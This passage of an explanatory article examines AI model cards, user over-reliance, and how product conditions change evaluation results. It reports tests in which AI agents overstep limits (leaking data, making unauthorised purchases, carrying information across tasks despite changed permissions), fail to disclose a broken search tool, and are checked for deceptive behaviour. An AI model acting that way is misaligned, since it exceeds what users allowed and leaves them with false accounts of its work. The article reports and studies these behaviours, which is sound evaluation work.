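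In this section, OpenAI advised companies building on GPT-4 to document what their products could and couldn't do, avoid misleading claims about them, and tell users to evaluate the output critically. Its early studies also suggested that a model's cautious tone could itself encourage over-reliance, because users came to trust a model that seemed modest about its knowledge. Developers still face this problem. The section gave no figures for how often users accepted wrong answers.

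The emphasis later moved to emotional attachment. The GPT-4o card of August 2024 had a section on "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance", about people who treat the model as a companion. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a score for emotional reliance. OpenAI simulates long conversations with difficult users and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. It also tests how the model treats users under 18.

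These tests are valuable, but they measure emotional attachment. A lawyer who files an invented case because the brief looked professional isn't emotionally attached to the chatbot. A test that grades only the model's messages also can't show what a person does with them. Measuring over-reliance requires studies with human participants, such as the experiments with planted errors, and these are slower and more expensive than running prompts through a model.

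OpenAI's marketing now encourages the opposite attitude to the one it recommended in 2023. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company tells users they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". That confidence may be justified, since Astra makes fewer errors than its predecessor. But the GPT-4 card warned about this situation, in which a better model gives people less reason to check its work.

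### From the model to the product

A model card describes a model under test conditions, but writers use the model through a product. The product's developer adds instructions that the user never sees, connects a search tool, chooses how long the model may reason and designs the interface, and any of these choices can change the error rate.

OpenAI tested models in simulated workplace software and counted unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. Adding instructions about when to ask for the user's approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A company that changes models therefore can't assume that its old prompts will work as well as before.

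Sometimes a product should do better than the model card suggests. OpenAI tested for deceptive behaviour without the standard instructions that it uses in ChatGPT and its other products to prevent such behaviour. A company that builds a writing tool on the model may have to write its own instructions, and until it tests them it won't know whether its tool behaves more like ChatGPT or like the model without instructions.

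In other cases the product may do worse. Forlini reports that the scores in OpenAI's announcement are the highest each model reached at any level of reasoning effort. Longer reasoning costs more and takes more time, so a tool that suggests the next sentence as someone types is unlikely to use the highest-scoring setting. Many tools will also run a cheaper model. When OpenAI tested its cheaper models with the search tool unavailable, GPT-6 Sol's failure rate was nearly 16 times lower than its predecessor's, but the rate for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, was only about three times lower. A developer therefore needs the figure for the model its product uses.

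In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card reporting separate tests of one of its products, "dots", which are agents that run continuously and handle tasks across email, chat and other applications. Dots use the same model, but it can work for much longer. In the test with the broken search tool, Astra did not disclose the problem in 2.5% to 3.3% of cases under the product's conditions, which include a time budget, compared with 1.6% at its maximum reasoning setting. Both rates are low.

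Long use had a larger effect. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the permissions kept changing, and counted moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. The rate was 8.6% with five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% with ten. Most tests of references use a single request, so they might miss errors made by a writing tool that keeps a whole book or a year of client reports in context, such as crediting one client's figures to another.

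The developer of a writing tool could publish something similar without the hundreds of pages that a frontier model seems to require. Superhuman's public list of AI suppliers is no substitute. The short format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards would be enough for a table of results from the finished product, with its own prompts, search and database checks switched on. A useful version would give:

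- how many references the company tested, in which subjects, and how many were invented, corrupted or unsupported
- the longest passage in ordinary drafts that matched existing text
- how many planted errors writers accepted, and how many correct suggestions they rejected
- which model the product used, at which settings, and the date of the test

The date matters because the model can change while the product's name and interface stay the same. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. A developer that tested its tool in spring may therefore be selling a somewhat different one by autumn, and would have to repeat the test to know whether the results still hold.
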